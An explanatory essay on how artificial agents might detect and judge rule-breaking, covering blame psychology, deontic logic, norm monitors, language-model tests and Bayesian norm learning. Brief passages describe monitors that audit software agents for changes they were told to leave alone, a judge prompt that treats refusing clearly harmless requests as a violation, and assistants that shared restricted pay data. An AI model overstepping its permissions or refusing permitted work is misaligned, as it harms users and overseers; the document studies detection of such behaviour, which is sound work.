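# Can artificial agents interpret rule-breaking and moral motives as people do?

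## Norms, violations and how people judge them

A norm is a standard for what someone must, must not or may do in a given situation. Speed limits are norms, and so are the unwritten rules about queues. Unlike laws of nature, norms can be broken. Software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, now work alongside people and other programs in settings governed by norms. They witness violations and commit some themselves. Computer scientists, psychologists and moral philosophers have each studied part of the question of whether such an agent could understand a broken rule roughly as a person would.

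Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that detecting a violation is only the start of understanding it. In their example, a driverless taxi exceeds the limit in a 50 km/h zone on an empty, dry road with good visibility. It may be speeding because its passenger is in a hurry, or because the passenger is gravely ill. In a third case, a private car speeds everywhere, whatever the limit, because its rich owner wants the world to know that fines do not matter. A speed camera would record the same thing each time, but few people would treat the three alike. The hurried trip deserves a fine, the emergency is a good reason to cancel one, and fining the rich owner seems to have little point.

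An older study, *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), measured how a human driver's motive affects judgments of his role in a crash. It had 174 psychology students read about John, who was driving about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone when he hit another car at an intersection. Half read that he was rushing home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he was rushing to hide a vial of cocaine. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students rated John's responsibility for the accident at 6.10 on average in the present version and 6.98 in the cocaine version. Asked for the primary cause of the crash, 43 of 87 named John in the present version and 69 of 87 in the cocaine version. Whether another driver was also at fault had a larger effect than motive. John's average responsibility rating was 4.13 when the story included a second driver who had run a stop sign, compared with more than 7.6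 when the other factor was spilled oil or a branch hiding the sign.

### The basic terms

There are three basic kinds of norm: obligations (what an agent must do), prohibitions (what it must not do) and permissions (what it may do). The speed limit is a prohibition on driving faster than 50. A violation is conduct contrary to a norm that applies, whether or not the agent meant it, so a taxi that misreads a sign and drives at 60 still commits a violation. Disobedience is intentional violation. The hurried taxi, the ambulance-like taxi and the show-off's taxi all disobey.

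A sanction is a reaction by others that penalizes a violation, from a fine to being ignored. It can fall on someone other than the violator. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a house robot that has served its owner two beers. When the owner asks for another, the robot is low on battery and goes off to charge instead. The sanction is a complaint to the manufacturer and a claim for reimbursement.

Unlike a constraint, a norm can be violated. If an engineer fitted the taxi with a limiter that cut the power at 50 km/h, it could not break the speed limit. Computer scientists call this regimentation. In digital environments, blocking an action is often easier than policing it, but the limiter would also hold back the taxi with the dying passenger. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that designers can write down constraints for every situation only in small, controlled environments, and that frequent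 disobedience can be a useful sign that a norm serves its purpose badly. Regimentation removes that sign. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) add that obligations and prohibitions translate fairly naturally into constraints, but permissions do not seem to. They treat norms as "soft constraints", which means that a system has to include some account of what happens after a violation.

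What happens after a violation often depends on whether the violator has an excuse or a justification. An excuse shows that the violator could not help it, as when the taxi's brakes fail on a hill. A justification shows that the violation was right in the circumstances, as with the medical emergency. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) gives a traffic example. A driver who hits the car in the next lane might offer the excuse that it was in the blind spot, or the justification that the alternative was hitting a girl in the crosswalk.

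Excuses matter in philosophy because they separate two judgements that people usually make together. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, distinguishes judging that an act was wrong from judging that the agent is to blame for it. In an example from *Situational dependence and blames arrow* (2024), a dog-walker stressed by a phone call leaves the dog's droppings behind. Leaving them was plausibly wrong, but it is less clear how far the walker is responsible for that wrong.

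Scholars disagree about where to draw the line between excuse and justification, as their treatment of duress shows. Malle and colleagues count acting under threat as a justification, since the agent acts intentionally and does what any reasonable person would do. The moral philosopher Bernard Gert, on whom Slavkovik and colleagues draw, lists duress among the excuses. A taxi that speeds because a hijacker is threatening the passenger could therefore be classed as either justified or excused, and anyone who programs an agent to sort violations has to choose one.

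Responsibility here means the degree to which an agent is accountable for an outcome, and blame means the moral criticism the agent deserves after excuses and justifications are considered. Both definitions follow *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026). A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital is responsible for speeding but deserves little or no blame for it. Malle and colleagues avoid the word "responsibility" altogether, objecting that psychologists have used it to mean causality, obligation, intentionality and blame. Their objection is fair, but the word is useful if it is used only in the sense defined here.

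### From a violation to blame

Psychologists have proposed several models of how people get from noticing that something went wrong to blaming someone. In *Judgments of Responsibility*, Weiner (1995) proposed that people first ask whether a person or the situation caused the outcome. If it was a person, they ask whether that person could have controlled the cause, and then whether there were mitigating circumstances. According to Weiner, people tend to feel anger at someone whose plight has a controllable cause and pity if the cause is uncontrollable, and these feelings then alter how willing they are to help. The evidence for this link is strong, and Reisenzein (2014) judged that probably no other cognitive theory of emotion had been tested so extensively.

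Shaver, in a 1985 book on the attribution of blame, proposed more stages between cause and verdict. People first decide whether a human being caused the harm. They then consider whether that person foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted freely, which together determine moral responsibility. They blame the person only if no acceptable justification or excuse remains. Alicke (2000) notes in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* that Shaver did not claim everyone follows this sequence, only that judgements which depart from it are more likely to contain errors. The model therefore partly describes how people ought to blame. A machine built on it might judge more consistently than its users do, which they may or may not want.

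Of the three, the path model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe describes what people actually do in the most detail. Its main idea is that people follow one of two paths, depending on whether they judge an act to be intentional. The taxi can illustrate this if we treat it, for now, as an agent that people can blame.

People start judging a violation by detecting an event that breaks a norm. Malle and colleagues regard this as the easy part, and cite studies in which people on the autism spectrum, psychopaths and patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex all recognised violations and told different kinds apart.

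People next consider whether an agent caused the event. They already know that one was involved if the event is a taxi doing 70, but not if it is a dent in a parked car. They can sensibly blame an agent only if the norm applies to it and it can understand norms, remember them and intentionally adjust its conduct. Whether a driverless taxi meets these conditions is debatable. If it doesn't, people may still blame someone else, because they also blame those who should have prevented a harm. When a pit bull roams a park and bites a child, they blame the owner who left it off the leash. They could blame a taxi company for the same reason.

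People then ask whether the agent acted intentionally. In Malle and colleagues' account of the ordinary concept, a fully intentional act involves a desire, a belief about how the act will serve it, an intention, the skill to carry it out and awareness of doing so. People usually judge whether an act was intentional immediately, and rarely check each component.

If the act was intentional, people next consider the agent's reasons, which can justify or aggravate it to varying degrees. Selfish or vengeful goals typically increase blame, while serving a greater good or reasonably believing oneself to be in danger reduces it. More serious violations need stronger justification, so an emergency that justifies driving at 70 km/h on an empty road would not obviously justify the same speed past a school at closing time. Children understand by about age five that deliberate harm is worse than accidental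 harm, but they master justification only gradually between five and nine. There is no obvious reason to expect a machine to learn easily how good or bad a reason is.

If the act was unintentional, people no longer consider the agent's reasons. They ask whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event and whether it had the capacity to. Suppose the taxi sped because its stored map gave the limit as 70. Any vehicle on a public road has a duty to observe the limit, so the judgment depends on capacity, which means being able to foresee the problem and physically able to avert it. People could blame the taxi if a 50 sign was clearly visible at the roadside, but snow over the sign would be a fair excuse. The evidence that capacity matters is better than the evidence that duty does, because most experimenters have used stories in which the duty was never in doubt.

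Malle and colleagues present this order as a default that people can shorten. For example, someone who sees a teenager bump into a stranger, hold a wallet for a moment and run does not stop to consider whether the teenager acted intentionally.

Earlier studies had tested pieces of the model, and the first tests of the whole came from Malle's own laboratory. In one experiment, participants read about norm-breaking events and could ask anything they liked before deciding who was to blame. They mostly asked about causes first, then about intention once they knew that an agent was involved, and then about reasons once they knew the act was intentional. Their questions fitted the model less closely when events were unintentional, as people often asked about prevention but also about background details and who else might have been involved. In a second experiment, the researchers offered pieces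 of information, and people were fastest to accept the kind the model predicted, even with only two seconds to decide.

A separate experiment tested the split between the two paths. Participants read, for instance, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people assume was an accident, and rated how much blame he deserved. Some then learned that Eric had a reason for doing it, so they had to switch to the intentional path. They took longer to revise their ratings than participants who learned more about whether Eric could have prevented the injury. In a follow-up, the delay persisted even when switching paths was far more common than staying on the same one, which ruled out surprise as the explanation.

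Not everyone accepts this order. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, distinguish "blame-late" models, in which blame follows inferences about the agent's mind, from "blame-early" models, in which it comes before them. Alicke defends a blame-early model, in which people react at once to a harm and to whoever seems behind it. A negative reaction then leads them to interpret the evidence in favour of blame, by exaggerating how much control the person had or by lowering their standards of proof. On this view, the students who read about the cocaine disliked John and so exaggerated his part in the crash. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues for a process that runs in both directions and repeats, as people imagine how things might have gone differently.

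Malle and colleagues reply that people may reasonably guess that John drives faster and pays less attention when he is hiding cocaine than when he is hiding a present, which would make his motive evidence about his driving. Alicke did not measure whether the students made that guess, so the experiment cannot settle the question. Four later studies from Malle's laboratory tested more directly whether people want to blame. If they do, they should raise their blame ratings readily after bad news about the agent and lower them reluctantly after good news. Participants changed their ratings about equally in both directions, which is evidence against a general desire to blame but does not rule out bias in some cases.

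The dispute matters for anyone building an artificial judge. If the path model is right, a program that weighs cause, intention, reasons, duty and capacity as people do should reach the same verdicts as people fairly often. If Alicke is right, the program will sometimes judge more fairly than people do, and matching their verdicts more closely would require deliberately giving it their bias.

### Where normative multi-agent systems came from

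Computer scientists approached violations as a design problem. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact, often with different owners and different goals. Its designers must create order without taking away the agents' autonomy, an old problem in sociology. People manage this largely with norms, and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, offered a way to write norms down. In 1993 the computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, quoted by Boella and colleagues, complained that specifications of computer systems mostly just ruled out illegal behaviour, when it was important to specify what should happen if it occurred.

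The two lines of work met in the study of normative multi-agent systems, in which several agents interact under norms that they can represent, follow or break. A symposium in Hatfield, England, in 2005 produced a first definition, under which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the system specifies how far they may change them. Participants in a second workshop, at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, agreed on a longer definition, which Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008) report in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*. This definition calls for mechanisms to represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify and enforce norms, to deliberate about them, and to detect when agents violate or fulfil them.

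The outlook changed along with the wording. In the older, legalistic view, someone at the top lays down norms, and agents comply mostly because of sanctions. In the newer view, which Boella and colleagues call interactionist, norms grow out of agents' dealings with one another, and agents may conform because their goals happen to coincide, because they feel part of a group or because they share its values. Virtual worlds were the favourite example at the time. In a workshop vote on future applications, more than half chose social scenarios such as the online world Second Life, and less than a fifth chose electronic commerce.

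Boella and colleagues arranged the field's ambitions in five levels of norm autonomy:

1. Off-line norm design: the designer imposes the norms and the system enforces them automatically. A taxi with a built-in limiter is at this level.
2. Norm representation: the system stores norms explicitly, so that agents can communicate and negotiate about them. The taxi now has the limit as a rule that it can mention to other vehicles.
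3. Norm manipulation: agents add and remove norms, following procedures that the system lays down.
4. Social reality: communities of agents recognise, create and enforce norms of their own as they interact.
5. Moral reality: the norms amount to a new morality.

In 2008 they placed existing systems on the first three levels and described research as moving towards the fourth. They left the fifth for the future and distinguished it from machine ethics, which they saw as concerned with how agents make decisions in light of norms, not with creating a new ethics.

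The 2007 definition leaves out motive, so a system could meet it fully and still treat the emergency and the joyride as the same event. Slavkovik and colleagues try to fill this gap by sorting disobedience into four types, each with its own institutional response.

### Three meanings of "as people do"

The claim that an agent interprets violations as people do could mean that it reaches the same verdicts, that it bases them on the same considerations, or that norms motivate it in the same way. Meeting one of these standards is weak evidence of meeting the others, so every step from stating a norm to acting on it has to be judged against all three.

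Verdicts are the easiest to check, because we can give people and the agent the same cases and compare their answers. But a crude rule can match people's verdicts in many cases. A program that forgives speeding whenever the destination is a hospital would clear the taxi with the dying passenger, but it would also clear one carrying someone late for visiting hours. Conversely, two people may both weigh a rule-breaker's reasons and still reach different verdicts, since communities and ideologies differ over which reasons justify which actions.

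Considerations need a different test, in which the experimenter changes one thing at a time, such as the illness or the visible road sign, and checks whether the agent's judgement shifts as a person's would. Yu and colleagues study judgements and considerations separately in large language models. They compare the models' answers with human labels, which the best model matched 58% of the time, and look inside some of the models for traces of factors such as intention and obligation. Considerations also matter because people have to defend blame. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes how communities set standards of evidence for blame and expect those who express it to point to appropriate evidence. People can say "it's just wrong" without explaining further, but they need reasons to blame someone, so an agent that blames someone should be able to give its reasons too.

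Recognising a norm is also different from being motivated to follow it, as psychopaths show most clearly. In the studies that Malle and colleagues review, psychopaths recognise violations and distinguish one kind from another, but do not care about the norms. They lack something close to what the sociologist Göran Therborn, as summarised by Boella and colleagues, calls normative action, which means acting from a wish to do the right thing rather than to pursue a goal or express an emotion.

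A self-driving taxi that obeys the speed limit only to avoid fines has no reason to slow down on an empty road with no camera. If its owner is happy to pay the fines, it has no reason to slow down anywhere. A taxi with something like the human pull towards following rules would have to treat the violation itself as a reason not to speed, even when no one was watching, but still be able to speed when its passenger was dying.

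## Stating a norm and detecting that it was broken

An agent cannot excuse, punish or avoid a violation it doesn't notice. People notice most violations easily, even when the norm is as vague as "don't drive too fast here". A program needs the norm stated in a form it can check an act against. Either a designer translates the norm into a formal language, or a language model reads it in ordinary words.

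### Norms as logic

Standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation and permission, adds one main symbol to ordinary logic: O*p*, which means that *p* ought to be the case. Something is then forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, explain that *p* is obligatory if it is true in every possible world that is an ideal alternative to the actual one. The logic's two main principles are that *q* is obligatory if both *p* and "*p* implies *q*" are obligatory, and that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

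If *s* means that the taxi is doing more than 50 km/h, the speed limit is O(not *s*), meaning that *s* ought to be false. The taxi violates the limit whenever O(not *s*) and *s* are both true. One odd consequence of this logic is that "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail the letter or burn it", because anyone who mails a letter has also mailed or burned it. Logicians usually dismiss this puzzle, called Ross's paradox, as a side effect of how people use the word "or". A bigger problem for designers is that the logic represents the obligations that hold in a situation but not the norms behind them, so a program cannot look up which rule the taxi broke. The basic version also doesn't represent time.

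### Conditions and deadlines

Many designers therefore store each norm as a record with several slots. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, use four: a condition that activates the norm, the thing it requires or forbids, a deadline after which it lapses, and a sanction. The taxi's speed limit could look like this:

> (in the 50 zone; FORBIDDEN: speed above 50; out of the zone; €100 fine)

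Obligations fit the same form. California's rules for driverless cars, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, require companies to clear their vehicles from an active emergency zone within two minutes of an order:

> (order received; REQUIRED: out of the emergency zone; two minutes since the order; penalty)

To check such a record, a program needs an exact definition of a violation. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) defines violations on a trace, a sequence of snapshots of the system. An agent breaks a prohibition if the condition holds in one snapshot, the forbidden thing is true in that snapshot or a later one, and the deadline has not arrived in any snapshot in between. It breaks an obligation if the condition holds, the deadline arrives, and the required thing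 was not true at any point from one to the other. A computer can check for either kind of violation in time proportional to the length of the trace.

Suppose a monitor logs a taxi at 48 and then 56 km/h in the zone, 49 just past the end of it, and 70 further on. The second reading is a violation. The fourth is not, because the third reading was already outside the zone. But if the third reading had been 70, the definition would have counted it as a violation even though the taxi had left the zone, because no earlier reading was outside it. To avoid this, the designer would have to forbid "in the zone and above 50".

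The 2018 paper expresses one 50 km/h limit as an obligation to drive below 50, clearly meaning for the whole length of the road. Under the 2021 definition, a driver could speed almost the whole way and still meet that obligation by slowing down just before leaving the road. That definition also means nobody can break an obligation whose deadline never arrives.

Some aims do not fit the form. A traffic authority wants to prevent collisions, but drivers do not directly control whether they collide, so the authority has to forbid something they do control, such as high speed.

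### How a monitor works

A monitor is a program, or part of one, that checks conduct against norms. It first has to establish the facts. For the taxi, these are its speed, its position and the speed limit on that stretch of road. In an office, they may come from computer records. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) detects violations by software agents entirely in code, by checking audit logs and the final state of the server to see whether an agent changed something it had to leave alone.

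The monitor then finds the norms whose conditions hold. If the taxi is in a 50 zone and has just received an order to clear the area, both of the norms above apply. They conflict if the taxi can only get out within two minutes by driving at 60. Standard deontic logic cannot describe this situation without contradiction, because its axioms rule out clashing duties. A designer has to add a ranking, perhaps one that puts emergency orders above speed limits.

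Finally, the monitor compares the conduct with the norms that remain. The result can be a violation, compliance or neither yet. For example, a taxi still inside the zone one minute after the order has not yet broken the obligation. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Monitoring norms*, describe monitors that track these results as states and move from one state to another with each event. Some can also report exactly which event caused the violation. However, the number of states can grow exponentially. Their survey also found that most designs for normative multi-agent systems assumed a monitor, and few included a working one.

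Most early monitors were designed on the assumption that they could observe every action. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, dropped that assumption. In their example, three robots move between six offices, and no robot may enter an occupied office. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. One robot takes a corridor with no camera from office E to office A, which another robot still occupies. A camera then films it leaving A. A program that has the robot's starting position can infer from this footage that it entered A. Sometimes the program can also infer that an unseen robot broke the norm without identifying which move it made, because every move open to it was forbidden.

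The method was tested in simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. With cameras in 40% of the corridors, an ordinary monitor detected 31% of violations, while one that reconstructed unseen moves detected 52%.

### Duties that arise from a violation

Breaking one duty often creates another, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation. For example, under a California law of September 2024, a manufacturer whose driverless car receives a notice of noncompliance must pass it to the state's motor vehicle department, normally within 72 hours (summarised in Plural Policy, 2024).

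Standard deontic logic handles these badly. The classic example comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them so beforehand.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that the man ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to. A logician can try to avoid the contradiction by giving the second and third statements the same structure, but then one of them becomes redundant. If "ought" applies to the whole conditional in both, the third follows from the first. If it applies only to the second half in both, the second follows from the fourth.

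The logic sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal ones. Once the man has stayed at home, no ideal world is possible, and the logic cannot rank the rest. The obvious repair is to rank all worlds from best to worst and ask what is true in the best ones where he stays at home. People naturally reason from facts to duties (he isn't going, so he shouldn't say that he is) and from one duty to another (he ought to go, so he ought to say so). Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that the repaired logic cannot allow both steps without bringing back the conflict.

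Another repair allows new facts to cancel earlier conclusions. The man's duty to go can then disappear once he has broken it, and the violation disappears with it, so the repair is useless for a monitor. It also makes a violation hard to tell from an exception. Suppose the rules for holiday cottages say that there must be no fence, that any fence must be white, and that a cottage near a cliff must have a fence. A white fence around an inland cottage satisfies the second rule but violates the first, while a white fence around a cottage near a cliff violates nothing, because the third rule makes an exception to the first.

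Programmers can avoid much of this by treating a violation as a fact that can activate other norms. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes a programming language in which a missed obligation can trigger a sanction, and the sanction can activate a second norm. One of its example rules imposes a fine unless there is an emergency. The emergency cancels the fine, but the agent has still missed its obligation.

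### Norms in plain language

Someone has to write these formulas, and He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024), in *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, complained that researchers used many incompatible formats and mostly tested them in simple settings. They gave language models the norms in English instead. Their pilot study used ten house rules and 80 computer-generated stories about a family of four, each a list of 6 to 30 events such as "Emily entered the sunroom". Three people judged each story, and the majority view counted as correct. ChatGPT-4 matched the majority view 86% of the time, Mixtral 81% and Llama 2 58%.

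ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that people saw and raised a false alarm in only 4% of the other cases. Together with its overall score of 86%, these figures imply that people saw a violation in roughly a fifth of cases. A program that always answered "no violation" would therefore have scored about 79%, only about seven points lower. ChatGPT-4 also did better on prohibitions (90%) than on obligations (83%). He and colleagues suggest this is because prohibitions are more common in the text that models learn from. Another possible reason is that people usually break an obligation by not doing something, and inaction doesn't show up in a list of events.

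Newer models do much better on simple stories. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models that can read both text and images. It used six versions of a story for each of five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering. In some versions a character follows the norm, with or without praise. In others a character breaks it and gets away with it, receives gentle advice or is scolded. In the last version, a bystander also scolds the other bystanders for not reacting. The models saw all 30 stories as short texts and as four-panel comic strips, and answered eight questions about each, including what the norm was and whether anyone broke it.

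On average, the models answered 95.3% of the questions correctly for the texts and 83.6% for the comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.8% and 92.5%. The stories about scolding bystanders were the hardest, with a median of 75% across texts and pictures, compared with 95.8% for ordinary violations. Two of the researchers wrote the answer key, although outside readers checked it for two of the five norms and almost always agreed. GPT-4o had also written the stories and drawn the pictures, which could have helped it. It still came first when another program redrew the pictures for one norm, but the researchers did not do a similar check for the texts.

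A formal rule gives the same answer every time, and a designer can trace that answer to a particular condition, but the rule covers only the situations that someone foresaw. A language model can apply a norm that no one has translated into code, even in an unanticipated situation, and can take account of context that would be hard to write into a formula. For example, the language-model judge in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) is instructed to flag only a "clear, substantive violation" of a platform's rules, and to treat refusing a request as a violation only if the request was clearly harmless. It would be very hard to define "substantive" or "clearly harmless" in code. But two models could interpret these words differently, and neither interpretation would be a mistake that a programmer could find and fix.

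### Where detection goes wrong

Sometimes the monitor lacks the facts it needs to detect a violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an assistant whose user asks it to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One harmless-looking file in the folder, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see. Nothing the assistant can read reveals this. In tests with 60 cases of this kind, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each carried out between 54 and 59 of the forbidden actions. A new human employee with the same information would probably have made the same mistakes.

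Wu and Gong then built a checker that had access to the missing facts. It copies the organisation's records, carries out the proposed action in the copy and tests whether the result breaks any of seven formal rules. It judged 93.0% of cases correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that inspects only the content of messages and files. They built the records for the test, so a real company with outdated records should expect lower accuracy.

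People may be more likely than a program to reach a verdict when the facts are incomplete. The human judges in He and colleagues' study could answer that there was not enough information, but they never did. When a model gave that answer, the researchers counted it as "no violation", so ChatGPT-4 may have given it in some of the cases where it was counted as missing a violation.

Vague or ambiguous terms cause another kind of error. ChatGPT-4 judged the rule against entering an occupied bathroom correctly in every story, but scored only 71% on a rule against disturbing the father in his study. Its lowest score was 63%, on a rule about keeping fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator. He and colleagues suspect this rule clashed with the common knowledge that some vegetables don't belong there. A designer who wrote the rule in code would have to settle such questions in advance, and might settle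 them differently from the family.

Unwritten norms are a bigger problem for formal monitors. The one that Criado and Such built treats everything as permitted unless a norm forbids it, so it cannot detect a breach of an unwritten norm. Language models are at least trained on a great deal of text about how people behave. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, using ambiguous requests instead of violations. Someone who says "hand me the mug" while serving drinks wants a clean one, but someone who is washing up wants a dirty one. To pick the right mug, a model has to find the norm that applies, as it would to detect a violation.

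The researchers showed 120 such scenes to 210 people and kept the 51 in which the expected object received or tied for the most votes. From these they generated 9,000 variations, covering seven norms and two conflicts between norms. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small, chose correctly about 44% of the time on average. Adding a precise formal description of the scene made almost no difference. Adding a list of the norms raised the average to 70.5%, and raised GPT-4.1 from 59.6% to 99.6%. The models were much better at applying norms they were given than at coming up with the norms themselves, although the list helped a great deal because it was short and included every norm in the test. An agent in an unfamiliar community would have no such list and would have to learn the norms by watching.

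Agreement between the people in the study was often no better than chance. Depending on the norm, between 31% and 65% of their answers picked out the expected object and nothing else. When given the list, GPT-4.1 matched the answer key far more consistently than they did. That is a good result for a program that has to apply a fixed rule, but it is not evidence that the program interprets norms as people do.

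Agreement was lowest when norms conflicted. In a library with books and dirty things on the floor, only 31% of answers picked out the dirty item alone, as the researchers' ranking required. Models that were good at choosing clean cooking tools tended to be bad at putting hazards before dirt. A designer can give a monitor a ranking of norms, but people may not agree on a ranking in cases like these.

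Even with complete facts and the right norms, a monitor would establish only that an agent broke a norm. Dastani and colleagues note that the agent that breaks a norm may not be the guilty party, and they leave the assignment of blame as an open problem. A monitor also cannot tell from the violation alone why the agent broke the norm. A rule that cancels the fine in an emergency works only if the program has information that there is an emergency, and the taxi's speed and position do not show whether its passenger is ill.

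## Learning unwritten norms by watching others

Many communities never write their norms down, and written norms can mislead. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) point out that courts and regulators make mistakes in enforcing rules, and that ordinary people also enforce them by criticising and excluding each other. The norms enforced in practice can therefore differ from the announced ones. Suppose a driverless taxi moves to a city where everyone drives at 55 km/h in the 50 zones and nobody minds. It can learn this only by watching the traffic, because the road signs show just the official limit.

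An observer learns more about unwritten norms when people give something up to act as they do. If drivers in a hurry drive slowly past a school on a straight, empty road, a norm would explain their behaviour better than their own interests. The evidence is stronger if many drivers do it, since they are unlikely to share some private reason. Counting how often people do something is not enough, because most regularities in behaviour are not norms. For example, drivers brake before a sharp bend for their own safety, and would do so even if nobody expected it of them.

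Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built a learner on this idea in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. It assumes that the agents around it may all be following the same norms while pursuing their own goals. It then calculates how well each possible norm would explain what they do.

### How belief in a norm grows

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose the taxi starts out 5% confident that drivers must slow to 30 past the school. If the norm exists, each driver has a 0.9 probability of slowing down. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.5, because some drivers would slow down anyway. After one driver slows down, the taxi's confidence should be:

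> (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.087

A probability of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19, and each driver who slows down multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Ten such drivers raise the taxi's belief to just under 0.95, and an eleventh raises it to 0.97. A driver who races past multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which cancels the effect of nearly three drivers who slowed down. If the twelfth driver does this, the taxi's belief falls from 0.97 to 0.87.

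The result depends heavily on the assumed probability of 0.5 that a driver would slow down without a norm. Suppose a speed bump outside the school makes 90% of drivers slow down whether or not there is a norm. Their slowing down is then no evidence of a norm. If the taxi fails to detect the bump and still uses 0.5, then after observing 11 cars it will assign a probability close to 1 to a norm that doesn't exist.

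### Norm-augmented Markov games

The two probabilities in the taxi example were made up. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner has to calculate such probabilities, using a mathematical model called a Markov game. In a Markov game, several agents act in a shared environment, one step at a time. Their actions together change the environment, and each agent receives a reward, a number measuring how well it is doing by its own standards.

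Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add norms to this model and call the result a norm-augmented Markov game. A norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 otherwise. Each agent starts with a prior for every norm, which is its initial probability that all agents comply with the norm nearly all the time. Each agent also has a violation cost, which lowers its reward when it breaks a norm it believes in, giving it a reason to comply even if nobody punishes it.

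When another agent acts, the learner updates its belief in each candidate norm in three steps:

1. It plans as if it were the other agent and the norm were in force. This gives a value for every action open to that agent, with the violation cost included.
2. It turns the values into probabilities. An action worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely (the mathematical constant *e*).
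3. It multiplies its old belief in the norm by the probability of the action that the other agent actually took, and rescales the result.

In the experiments, an apple is worth one point, and an agent loses one point for breaking a prohibition. An agent that believes it must not take its neighbour's apples therefore gains nothing by taking one. If it walks past a ripe apple on the neighbour's land, the learner becomes somewhat more confident that there is a norm against taking the neighbour's apples.

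The method relies on two simplifications. The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain, so it never has to work out what others believe about them. It also updates its belief in each norm as though no other norm were in force. Otherwise it would have to compare every possible combination of norms, and 68 candidates can be combined in about 300 billion billion ways.

### What the learner got right and wrong

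Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated orchard, where agents eat apples beside a river. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian") followed five norms. One prohibited taking apples from each other's land, another required the cleaner to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, and a third required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. Nobody punished violations. A fourth agent arrived without knowing the norms and had 300 steps to learn them.

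The newcomer considered 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations), which the researchers generated by combining features of the game. Some were sensible, and others were odd, such as a ban on moving while facing north. As in the taxi example, the newcomer's belief in each norm started at 0.05, and it accepted a norm when that belief reached 0.95.

By the end, averaged over 13 runs, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the real norms (its recall), but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real (its precision). That works out to about 13 accepted norms, of which about four were real. A quarter of the way through, its recall was 25% and its precision 47%, so watching for longer helped it find the real norms but also led it to accept more false ones.

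Some of the false norms were harmless. The list included seven versions of the cleaner's duty, with thresholds from 30% to 60% dirt. Anyone who thinks the cleaner must act at 30% will also expect action at 40%, but the precision score counts the belief about 40% as a mistake. Because the learner updates each norm separately, one act of cleaning can raise its belief in several versions.

Other mistakes were more serious. The farmer had trouble paying the cleaner because it had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples. The learner often took the missing payments as a sign that there was no duty to pay, and after 300 steps its average belief in the duty was only 0.4. A person who saw the farmer chasing the cleaner while carrying apples would probably guess that the farmer was trying to pay. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that a better learner would have to distinguish failing at a duty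 from not having one.

The learner also mistook things that never happened for things that were forbidden. In some runs, it inferred that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. No agent followed such a rule. The river rarely got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it. As in the taxi's mistake about the speed bump, the learner attributed to a norm something that had another cause.

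People have some reason to treat common behaviour as approved behaviour. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites research showing that behaviour adults speak of with approval is, on average, more common than other behaviour. Someone who guesses that people ought to do what most people do will therefore often be right, but will sometimes mistake a habit for a norm.

Earlier methods, in which agents learn norms by trial and error, need millions of steps, while this one needs 300. The comparison overstates the newer method's advantage, because its learner started with an accurate model of the orchard and a list of candidate norms that included all five real ones. It only had to choose from the list, but an agent in a real town would have to come up with the candidates first. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply them.

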